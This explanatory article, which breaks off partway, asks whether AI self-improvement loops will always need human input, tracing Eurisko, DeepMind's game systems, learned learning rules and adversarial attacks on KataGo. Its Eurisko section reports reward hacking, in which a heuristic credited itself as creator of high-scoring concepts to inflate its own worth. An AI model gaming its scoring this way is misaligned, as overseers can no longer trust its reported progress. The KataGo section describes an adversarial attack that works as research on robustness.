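# Whether AI improvement loops will always need human inputs

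## What people supply to an improvement loop, and the two positions

In an AI improvement loop, a person or program judges a system's outputs, which are then used to improve the system or its successor. Examples include a chess program that trains on games against itself and a language model that trains on its own answers that passed a test. In the most ambitious version, now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. The idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors.

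In practice, improvement loops still involve people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study loops in which an automatic signal scores the outputs while people audit the results and control what goes into use. Whether people will always be needed affects how fast AI can develop. If each improvement takes an hour of an expert's attention, the supply of experts limits the pace, however fast the computers are.

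*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvement can run through a system of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, and need not mean one program rewriting its own code. A claim that an improvement loop is "autonomous" therefore has to specify how much people do, and at which point in the loop they do it.

### The five parts of a loop

A loop has five parts. The problem source determines what the system practises on. The generator produces attempts, and the verifier checks whether each one is good. The updating rule changes the system based on the results. Selection determines which outputs, training runs or research directions to keep and build on.

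*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system small enough to describe fully in these terms. A team at DeepMind trained it to write short sorting routines in assembly language, the elementary instructions that a processor executes. The team set the problems, which were to sort three, four or five numbers with as few instructions or in as little time as possible. They turned each problem into a single-player game in which a move appends one instruction to the program. The generator was a neural network that guided a search through possible next instructions. The verifier ran the program on test sequences, compared the results with the correct order, and added a reward for shortness or measured speed. The updating rule adjusted the network so that its first guesses came closer to the moves the search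 eventually favoured.

AlphaDev found a 17-instruction routine for sorting three elements, where the best human one had 18, and a 42-instruction routine for sorting five, where the best human one had 46. The researchers then chose which routines to submit, translated them into C++ and sent them for review to LLVM, a software project whose standard library several million people use. For five elements, they submitted a 43-instruction routine because it made for more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one, which the reward for shortness had ranked higher.

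Earlier writers divided the loop in much the same way. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) has an instance selector, a performance element, a critic and a learning element. MIT's *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004) separates the critic from the standard it applies. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) has a generator, a verifier and an updater, and draws its problems from a fixed battery of tasks. None of these schemes treats choosing among finished results as a separate part, though AlphaDev shows why it should be one. All of them define the parts by function, so anything that can do the job can fill the role. In TEIRESIAS, a 1970s system for improving the rules of a medical program, a person served as the critic.

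### How often people have to supply it

Human inputs differ in how often the loop needs them. People give some per item, such as a label on each example or a verdict on each answer. They give others per task, such as a reward function, or per system, such as the learning algorithm. The purpose of the whole undertaking they may have to give only once. The total of human hours H is then

H = h(item) × items + h(task) × tasks + h(system) × systems + h(purpose)

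where each h is the time that one such input takes. A loop that makes a million attempts at one task pays the item term a million times if a person judges every attempt, and not at all if a test suite does. Somebody still has to write the test suite, which adds to the task term. When developers say that a system has shed a human input, they have often moved it from a frequent class to a rarer one.

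AlphaDev's item term was zero during training. Its task term was small but not zero, because the team had to supply 80 new inputs with the correct outputs when they moved from sorting to decoding a data format. The algorithm extended AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind game-playing program, so people had already done most of the work counted in the system term.

The kind of input does not determine its class. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) records and classifies every message that a researcher sent to a team of AI agents over 34 days. The agents were competing to predict how human cells respond when experimenters suppress particular genes. They ran 4,550 experiments, but the contest's official grader returned only two results a day. Rules that the researcher could write down held after being stated once. For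 example, the researcher kept prompting the agents from Day 16 to use both daily submissions, and this became a standing rule on Day 21. But the researcher had to keep giving judgments about where to spend computing time and effort, even after the team had built a tool for the purpose.

A few short messages a day from the researcher were enough, and some of them mattered a great deal. The researcher noticed that one of the six metrics in the official score was zero in every entry, and the resulting change to the agents' local scoring led to the largest single gain of the campaign. Human input also slowed the work at one stage, when every submission needed the researcher's approval and a week passed with only one official result. This evidence comes from one campaign, and nobody can rerun it without the researcher to see how much worse the results would have been.

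### Eurisko

The same difficulty arises in a much older case, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976. It stored its knowledge as concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) and could alter both. In 1981 Lenat applied it to a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that he typed in 146 concepts, supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, and picked the topic with a cursor. Eurisko then varied the fleets and fought them against one another in simulation. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and wrote general design rules that would have favoured the winner.

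The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Almost all the other entrants brought around twenty ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament that July, and a redesigned fleet won in 1982 under changed rules.

After about every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results, weeded out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. Over 1,300 hours of computing, that comes to roughly a hundred sessions. He split the credit for the win "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone.

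That split is one participant's estimate, and his explanation of it cuts two ways. Some of the errors he removed would have cost Eurisko a great deal of time before it corrected them. There he was saving time, and a faster computer might have done as well. But he also saw the significance of some designs that the program had not recognised as important, and speed alone does not obviously replace that. A run without the morning weeding would help to tell the two apart, and Lenat describes none. (One may still be possible. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts finding the code in Stanford's archives in November 2023.)

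Weeding also guarded against what is now called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson about a heuristic whose recorded worth kept rising even though it did nothing useful (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). It looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

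The task term eventually limited Eurisko, because each new field needed many new concepts and starting heuristics. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox write in LessWrong's entry on the program that this is why Lenat started Cyc, a vast hand-built database of common sense.

### The input ledger

The table below has a column for each input that people have supplied to loops: data, problems, checks, the learning algorithm, the choice of results and purpose. Data shapes the generator, and the next four inputs correspond to the loop's other four parts. Purpose is outside the loop and is what the other inputs are for. Each entry shows who or what supplied the input and, where people did, how often.

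| System | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, 1981 | People, per task: 146 concepts and a starting fleet | People chose the topic; the program made its own opponents | Simulated battles, under rules that people entered per task | People; the program added heuristics, but its changes to its own control code always caused bugs | Program, with people weeding about every 12 hours | People |
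| AlphaDev, 2023 | No human example programs | People, per task | Tests and timing, which people set up per task | People, per system | Program in training; people at release | People |
| Gene-response campaign, 2026 | People supplied 7 datasets; agents added 6 | People, once: the contest | Official grader, twice a day; in between, a stand-in that the agents kept revising | People, in repeated updates; the language models stayed fixed | Agents, with people approving each submission at first and setting rules later | People |

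The checks column has changed the most, while the purpose column has not changed. In all three rows, a program now judges each attempt, and people set up and repair that program.

### Two positions

One reading of such a table is that the remaining human entries are temporary. This transient position holds that every human input can be replaced without loss, and that human hours per unit of improvement fall toward zero. Chojecki calls the end point "ignition", at which a system turns computing power into capability without human intervention. The transient position would be false if some human input remained irreplaceable as systems grew stronger, so that removing it harmed a good system as much as a poor one. It would also be false if human hours per unit of improvement, measured over several generations of systems, levelled off above zero.

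The structural position holds that at least one human input cannot be removed without the loop stopping or losing direction. Stopping is easy to see, but detecting a loss of direction requires two measures. In Chojecki's terms, these are an internal score, which the system uses to judge its own outputs, and an external score, which measures what it can actually do. A loop has lost direction when its internal score keeps rising but its external score does not. The structural position would be false if a loop ran for several generations after its start without human input, and its gains held up on an external score that people had kept out of the loop. Keeping such a score does not count as an input because the system receives nothing from it.

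Evidence from current systems cannot settle which position is right. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) observes that automated research works best where someone has already supplied the representation of the problem, the evaluation protocol and the criterion of success. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether it is a temporary stage or a lasting limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether fully autonomous loops might improve faster than exponentially or self-improvement might stall because good evaluation cannot be scaled up quickly enough.

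### External does not mean human, and a start is not a supply

Much of the argument for the structural position shows that a loop needs something from outside the learner. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the echoes build into noise. He argues that something has to generate a signal and something has to change it. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether a person has to do either. For example, the rules of Go determined who won each game that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against itself, and a processor's clock timed AlphaDev's programs.

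Chojecki's mathematics has the same gap. In his model the average change to a system's parameters θ is

v(θ) = E[V(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the system answers problem x with output y, and V is the internal score. Suppose V gives every output the same score c. The average change is then c times the average of ∇ log π, and that average is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are. A loop whose verifier cannot tell good from bad therefore goes nowhere on average. Nothing in the derivation says who or what has to compute V.

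The term "closed loop" can blur the difference between human input and other external information. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no person reviews its improvements. In a stricter sense, a closed loop receives no new external information after setup. AlphaDev's training loop was closed only in the first sense, because it kept receiving timings from real machines. It needed few of them because it learned to predict speed, and it measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. External signals that don't come from humans can also be slow. *From AGI to ASI* gives the manufacture of better chips as a step that no amount of machine intelligence can speed up arbitrarily.

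One objection is that people wrote the tests and built the clock. The control theorist Tsypkin argued decades ago, and *Models of Learning Systems* repeats, that learning without a teacher is something of an illusion, because a designer sets the standards of success at the outset, whether or not he is present afterwards. This is hard to dispute as a claim about origins. But an input that people give only once takes a fixed number of hours, so the human hours per unit of improvement approach zero as improvement accumulates. Human input limits the pace permanently only if it recurs. The structural position could therefore be true of purpose, in that no loop is possible unless a person once gave it an aim, while human hours still fall as the transient position predicts.

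Purpose might be such an input. Chen and colleagues describe a failure they call frame lock-in, in which a loop stays accurate, honest and stable while it optimises an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. If objectives go stale in this way, someone has to revise them from time to time. Chen and colleagues argue that noticing the failure requires criteria other than the loop's own. A second system could apply different criteria, but somebody would have had to choose those too.

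## From AlphaGo to machine-found learning rules, 2016 to 2025

Board games were the first field in which improvement loops dropped human inputs one at a time. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, published four game-playing systems: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each of the last three dropped a human input that the previous system had used. The main game was Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a loop can use them as an exact verifier that takes little compute. A computer cannot list every line of play, because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves.

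### AlphaGo: human games first, self-play second

Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, judged positions with a formula that experts had written by hand. AlphaGo used neural networks instead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe their training in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They first trained a "policy network" to predict the moves people chose, using 30 million positions from games played on an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the moves it had played in games it won. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

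The last stage was a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for it. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it trained on and 0.37 on new ones. People had not played enough games for the network to train on just one position from each, so the team had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each of those. This reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

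AlphaGo chose moves by combining the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It used the policy network to guide which moves to examine. It evaluated the resulting positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast playout to the end of the game.

People also designed the features that described each position to the policy network, and the small patterns of stones that guided the fast playouts. The hand-made features mattered less than one might expect, since a network given only the board and the recent moves still predicted 55.7% of human moves. Human examples mattered more, since the network trained to imitate people worked better inside the search than a copy trained further through self-play, even though the copy could beat it. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because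 people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training had concentrated on the single best one.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs) during play. A later version, usually called AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

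### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games, hand-made features and fast playouts all at once. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters, so its first moves were random. A single network replaced the policy and value networks, and it learned from the moves the search chose instead of from human moves. The training loop has six steps.

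1. The network f, with parameters θ, reads a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The vector p gives a probability for each move. The number v estimates the result for the player about to move, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. At each point in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beneath the move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N counts how often earlier simulations have tried the move, so likely but neglected moves get a turn. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value updates the averages along the path.
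3. The visit counts become a second set of move probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z = +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss, computed over positions from recent games:

   l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

6. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of training games.

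In the loss, the term (z − v)² is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The second term is large when the network's initial move probabilities differ from the search's. Suppose there are three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second term is then about 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term, with its small constant c, discourages extreme parameter values.

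The loop improves because the search looks ahead and so usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training moves that guess toward the search's output, so the next search starts from a better one. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the finished network rated 3,055 when it played its first guess and 5,185 when it used the search. The search could not correct itself if the network's values were wrong; that correction comes instead from the game's result, z, which the rules determine.

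After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. The three-day run included 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken about twelve years, but DeepMind ran many games at once. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games.

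Two comparisons by Silver and colleagues gave no sign that starting from human play was a lasting advantage. In the first, they trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero and started out stronger, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. In the second, the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games, by 89 games to 11. That match does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also kept the hand-made features and the fast playouts.

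Human moves are a per-item input in the previous section's terms, and AlphaGo Zero cut that input from 30 million positions to none. This saved hardly any researcher time, since the players had made those moves for their own enjoyment. It mattered because the method no longer needed a large record of expert play, which exists for Go but for few other problems. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) named protein folding and the search for new materials as problems where similar methods might work.

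AlphaGo Zero used randomness to get the variety that human games had given AlphaGo's search. It added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of every search, and for the first 30 moves of a game it chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most-visited move.

The paper also lists the knowledge of Go that remained. The program had the complete rules and used them in both search and play. Its network was a grid that matched the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so the program could turn each training position into eight. Human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the designers had to adjust the verifier, by switching to Tromp-Taylor scoring, before the loop could run without people.

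### AlphaZero: no symmetries and no gate

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a single method, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. They had to drop the earlier use of board symmetry because pawns move only forward and castling differs between left and right. The network learned from positions only as they occurred in play.

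The team also dropped the gate, the 400-game test that each new version of AlphaGo Zero had to pass. AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest parameters to produce games. The gate was automatic, so removing it saved no human judgement during training, but it did eliminate a rule that people had designed and a 55% threshold they had picked. Selection between versions was unnecessary here, presumably because the search and the game results kept improving the network. A third change was to the search settings. AlphaGo Zero had tuned them for Go by an automatic procedure, whereas AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

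AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo in under two hours. Both opponents relied on knowledge of their games that people had encoded by hand over decades. In the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Over 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Training AlphaZero took a lot of computing. DeepMind used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, to play the training games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. For Go, self-play took 170,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go, over four times as many as the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and then beat it by only 60 games to 40. AlphaZero may have needed some of the extra games because it no longer used the symmetries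 of the Go board, but the two runs differed in too many other ways to say how many.

AlphaZero used the same method for each game but trained a separate network from scratch each time. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero reduced the human input needed for each game, but people still had to write out the rules, encode the board and moves for the network, and set a maximum length after which a chess or shogi game counted as a draw.

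### MuZero: no rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game for every move it simulated. This is easy in chess, but nobody can write down the exact rules of most situations in the physical world. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules in the search with a model that the system learned from its own games. This system, MuZero, has three learned functions.

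- The representation function h turns what the system has observed, such as the last few board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f does what AlphaZero's network did, but from a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

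The search applies h once, to the real position, and then uses g and f to look ahead. To train all three functions together, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has actually played, imagines the same K = 5 moves, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened:

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(u, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the actual reward from the game, z is the final result (or, in long games, an estimate of it), and π is the set of move probabilities from the search. The three l terms measure the errors in predicted reward, value and move choice. No term requires a hidden state to look like a board, so the network can store any information that helps those predictions.

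MuZero's learned model replaced the rules that AlphaZero had used to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves throughout the search tree, and recognise when an imagined game had ended. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same result from there.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as those used in training. MuZero could also learn games whose rules nobody had written in a form a search could use, including 57 Atari video games, which it played from screen pixels. It outscored R2D2, the previous best system, in 42 of them.

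MuZero lacked the rules only for the positions it imagined while searching, although the paper describes it as mastering board games without any knowledge of their rules. Its actual games ran on a simulator that people had programmed to enforce the rules. The simulator gave MuZero the legal moves in the real position where each search began, ended the games and returned the score. People chose the games, the network architecture and the learning algorithm. They also used their knowledge of chess to design the input. AlphaZero had looked at the last eight positions, and MuZero's designers extended this to a hundred in chess so that it could predict draws correctly, since some draws depend on what happened many moves earlier.

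So the rules stayed in the loop, but people no longer gave them to the learner. Instead, they became an external signal, as defined in the previous section, that it had to learn from. This matters outside games because a robot or a chemical plant can also return results even if no one has written down its rules.

| System | Practice | Length of training | Hardware for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
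| AlphaGo | 30 million positions from people; 30 million self-play games for the value network | Several weeks | 50 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million games | 3 days | 64 GPUs for learning, plus machines for self-play | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million games | 40 days | 64 GPUs for learning, plus machines for self-play | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
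| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for learning | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | As for chess | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | As for chess | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero, each board game | Self-play; 1 million updates on 2,048 positions each | Until those updates were complete | 1,000 newer TPUs for self-play, 16 for learning | Level with AlphaZero, slightly ahead in Go |
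| MuZero, each Atari game | 20 billion screen frames | 12 hours | 32 newer TPUs for play, 8 for learning | Ahead of R2D2 in 42 of 57 games |

### Machines that find the learning rule

In all four systems, people wrote the learning rule, the formula for how experience should change the network. The loss functions above are examples. Because such a rule can be used for many tasks, the time spent writing it counts toward the system term of human hours, which the game systems had not changed.

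*AutoML-Zero* (2020), a project at Google, tried to find whole learning algorithms by evolution. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from examples. All three parts started empty. The search repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed it at random by adding, deleting or altering a basic mathematical instruction, and scored the result on small learning tasks.

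Almost all programs in such a space are useless, and it was not obvious that random changes would lead to useful ones. In one experiment, a "teacher" network with random parameters labelled the training data, and evolution produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error. Other experiments allowed a wider choice of instructions and used pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the researchers started from an existing algorithm, evolution adapted it to the task. It added something like dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, when there was a risk of memorising the examples. When learning had to be fast, it made the learning steps shrink over time.

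Researchers already knew these techniques, so the result is stronger evidence that a machine can find known ideas than that it can find new ones. People also supplied the list of permitted instructions, the three-part template, the tasks and the score.

Researchers next turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as the game programs did. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function. They had a program learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger successor, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

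An agent in DiscoRL chooses actions and produces extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes these outputs and the agent's rewards as input and determines the loss that the agent should reduce. The meta-network starts out random, so the losses it produces are useless at first. DeepMind ran hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all trained by the same meta-network. An outer process then estimated how well the agents performed, calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have altered that performance, and adjusted the meta-network to improve it. Repeating these steps produced an effective learning rule.

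The team trained a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games and applied it unchanged to two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on games outside both training sets, including the dungeon game NetHack. The discovered rules beat the best hand-designed methods on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in the search. Some of the extra predictions had acquired meanings that nobody specified, such as that a large reward was coming or that the agent would soon be less certain what to do.

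People no longer wrote the update rule by hand, but they had written the procedure that adjusted the meta-network. They also chose the space of rules that the meta-network could express, the outer objective, which was the agents' reward, and the environments. The environments mattered more than before, since Oh and colleagues found that the discovered rule improved as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex. Much of the human contribution had moved from designing a learning rule to assembling a good collection of environments.

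One collection can serve to find a rule that then trains any number of agents, so this does save human work. It is not yet recursive self-improvement. DiscoRL's rule trained game-playing agents, and those agents had no part in designing a better DiscoRL. (David Silver, who worked on DiscoRL and all four game systems, later founded a company to take learning from experience further.)

### The bitter lesson, and where the ingenuity went

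Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from this kind of history in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but progress then levels off. Eventually a rival approach overtakes theirs by applying much more computing to general methods, chiefly search and learning. Sutton gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He reasoned that because computing keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it gain over the years on those that depend on human knowledge.

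Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He held that these systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places than before. People design a network's architecture to suit the problem. The convolutional networks that dominate image recognition, for example, work partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. People also assemble enormous sets of labelled examples and design specialised chips. Brooks thought that any fair comparison had to count all of this work, along with the energy used.

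The game systems give some support to both views. Silver and colleagues support Brooks's point about architecture when they say that Go suits a convolutional network unusually well, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and concern neighbouring points. But they add that chess and shogi suit such a network less well, and AlphaZero still beat the best specialised programs at both games. The match between architecture and game evidently did not account for most of AlphaZero's strength.

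KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is better evidence for Brooks. It learns by self-play as AlphaZero does, but Wu improved the training method and put back some knowledge of Go, such as features that describe which stones are in danger of capture. He reported that these changes cut the computing needed about fiftyfold compared with similar programs. KataGo surpassed one of them, ELF OpenGo, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, whereas ELF had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

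The disagreement is therefore partly about time. If computing becomes fifty times cheaper, a program without Wu's improvements can catch up with the KataGo of 2019, as Sutton would predict. Until then, the person with the good ideas is ahead, and may have had more of them by the time the program catches up. Human ingenuity can thus speed up AI development even where an improvement loop would eventually have reached the same point without it. DiscoRL automated part of the design work that people were still doing when Brooks wrote, which shows that the human roles he listed are not permanent either.

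### AlphaStar: where random play does not reach

Self-play from a random start works only if random moves sometimes produce a result the system can learn from. In Go they always do, because every finished game has a winner, even when both players move at random. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, random moves are unlikely to score, because the first points come only after a long and exact series of moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero, despite using a great deal of computing, scored 0 in that game, where human testers averaged 4,753, and 0 in Pitfall, where they averaged 6,464.

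DeepMind met the same difficulty on a larger scale in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each moment. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, the system DeepMind built for the game. AlphaStar used human data, which AlphaGo Zero had done without two years earlier.

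AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating people in about 970,000 recorded games. During later self-play, the training penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour and often rewarded it for following the opening plans of particular human players. Without this help, it tended to forget unusual strategies or never find them. In a comparison without the human data, performance fell drastically. The finished system ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official ladder.

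AlphaStar also needed more than one kind of opponent. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a program that practises only against its latest version may cycle through strategies without getting stronger. DeepMind trained a "league" in which some agents only looked for weaknesses in the main ones.

How much this supports the structural position depends on why the human games helped. They showed the learner which parts of an immense space to explore, but AlphaStar doesn't show that only people can provide such hints. The experiment only compared training with and without human data, and a better exploration method or far more computing might have worked as well.

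### KataGo: a gap that self-play left

Even in Go, self-play left weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their method was much like AlphaZero's, except that the program always played KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's own network to predict its opponent's replies during search. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

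The attacking program beat KataGo without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. Its most important strategy lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The position is not especially deep, and once the researchers had seen how the attack worked, a strong human amateur could use it to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help. The attack also worked, less often, on other programs of the same kind.

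KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, but neither side had any habit of building such rings and attacking them, so nothing in training had corrected its misjudgement of them. Its results against itself and against ordinary opponents gave no warning. In the terms of the previous section, the internal score was excellent and an external one, a new kind of opponent, exposed the fault. (Later theoretical work turns the idea that training must reach the situations that matter into a formal condition called coverage.)

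KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training, so people were again selecting problems for the loop. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design that language models use. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each of them, usually with another version of the ring.

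The second defence was a loop that produced its own attackers, and several rounds of it did not close the gap. But the attacker that found the original weakness was also a program. People decided to look for a weakness and set up the search, but they did not have to know where the weakness was. KataGo lacked a source of problems different from itself, and these results leave open whether people have to keep supplying one.

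### The ledger from AlphaGo to DiscoRL

| System | Data | Problems | Checks | Learning algorithm | Choice of results | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | People: 30 million positions, plus hand-made features; self-play for the value network | Human games, then its own games | Human moves, then the rules of Go | People | People chose which trained networks to combine | People |
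| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Self-play only; people supplied the symmetries | Its own games | Rules, with scoring that people adapted | People | Program, by the 55% gate | People |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Self-play only | Its own games, in three games that people chose | Rules, which people entered per game | People, with nearly the same settings for every game | No gate; the latest version always continued | People |
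| MuZero, 2019 | Its own play | Its own play, in 60 games that people chose | Simulator that people built, with legal moves at the root | People; the program learned the model for its search | No gate; the latest version continued | People |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | People: about 970,000 recorded games | A league of its own versions, some trained to find weaknesses | Rules of the game, plus a reward for resembling human play | People | Program, by results within the league | People |
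| KataGo, 2019, and after the attacks | Self-play, plus features that people designed | Its own games; later also positions that people selected | Rules of Go | People | Program | People |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | People, and random "teacher" networks | People, per set of tasks | Accuracy on those tasks | Evolution, from instructions and a template that people chose | Program, by score | People |
| DiscoRL, 2025 | Agents' own experience | People: 57, then 103 environments | Rewards built into the environments | Learned by the meta-network; people wrote the outer procedure | Program, by the agents' performance | People |

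## Language models that do without labels, answers and set problems, 2022 to 2026

The game systems could learn without human examples because even random play led to a result and the rules always determined who had won. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have neither advantage. A network with random parameters produces strings of characters that answer no question, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. There are also no fixed rules for judging whether a summary is fair or medical advice is sound.

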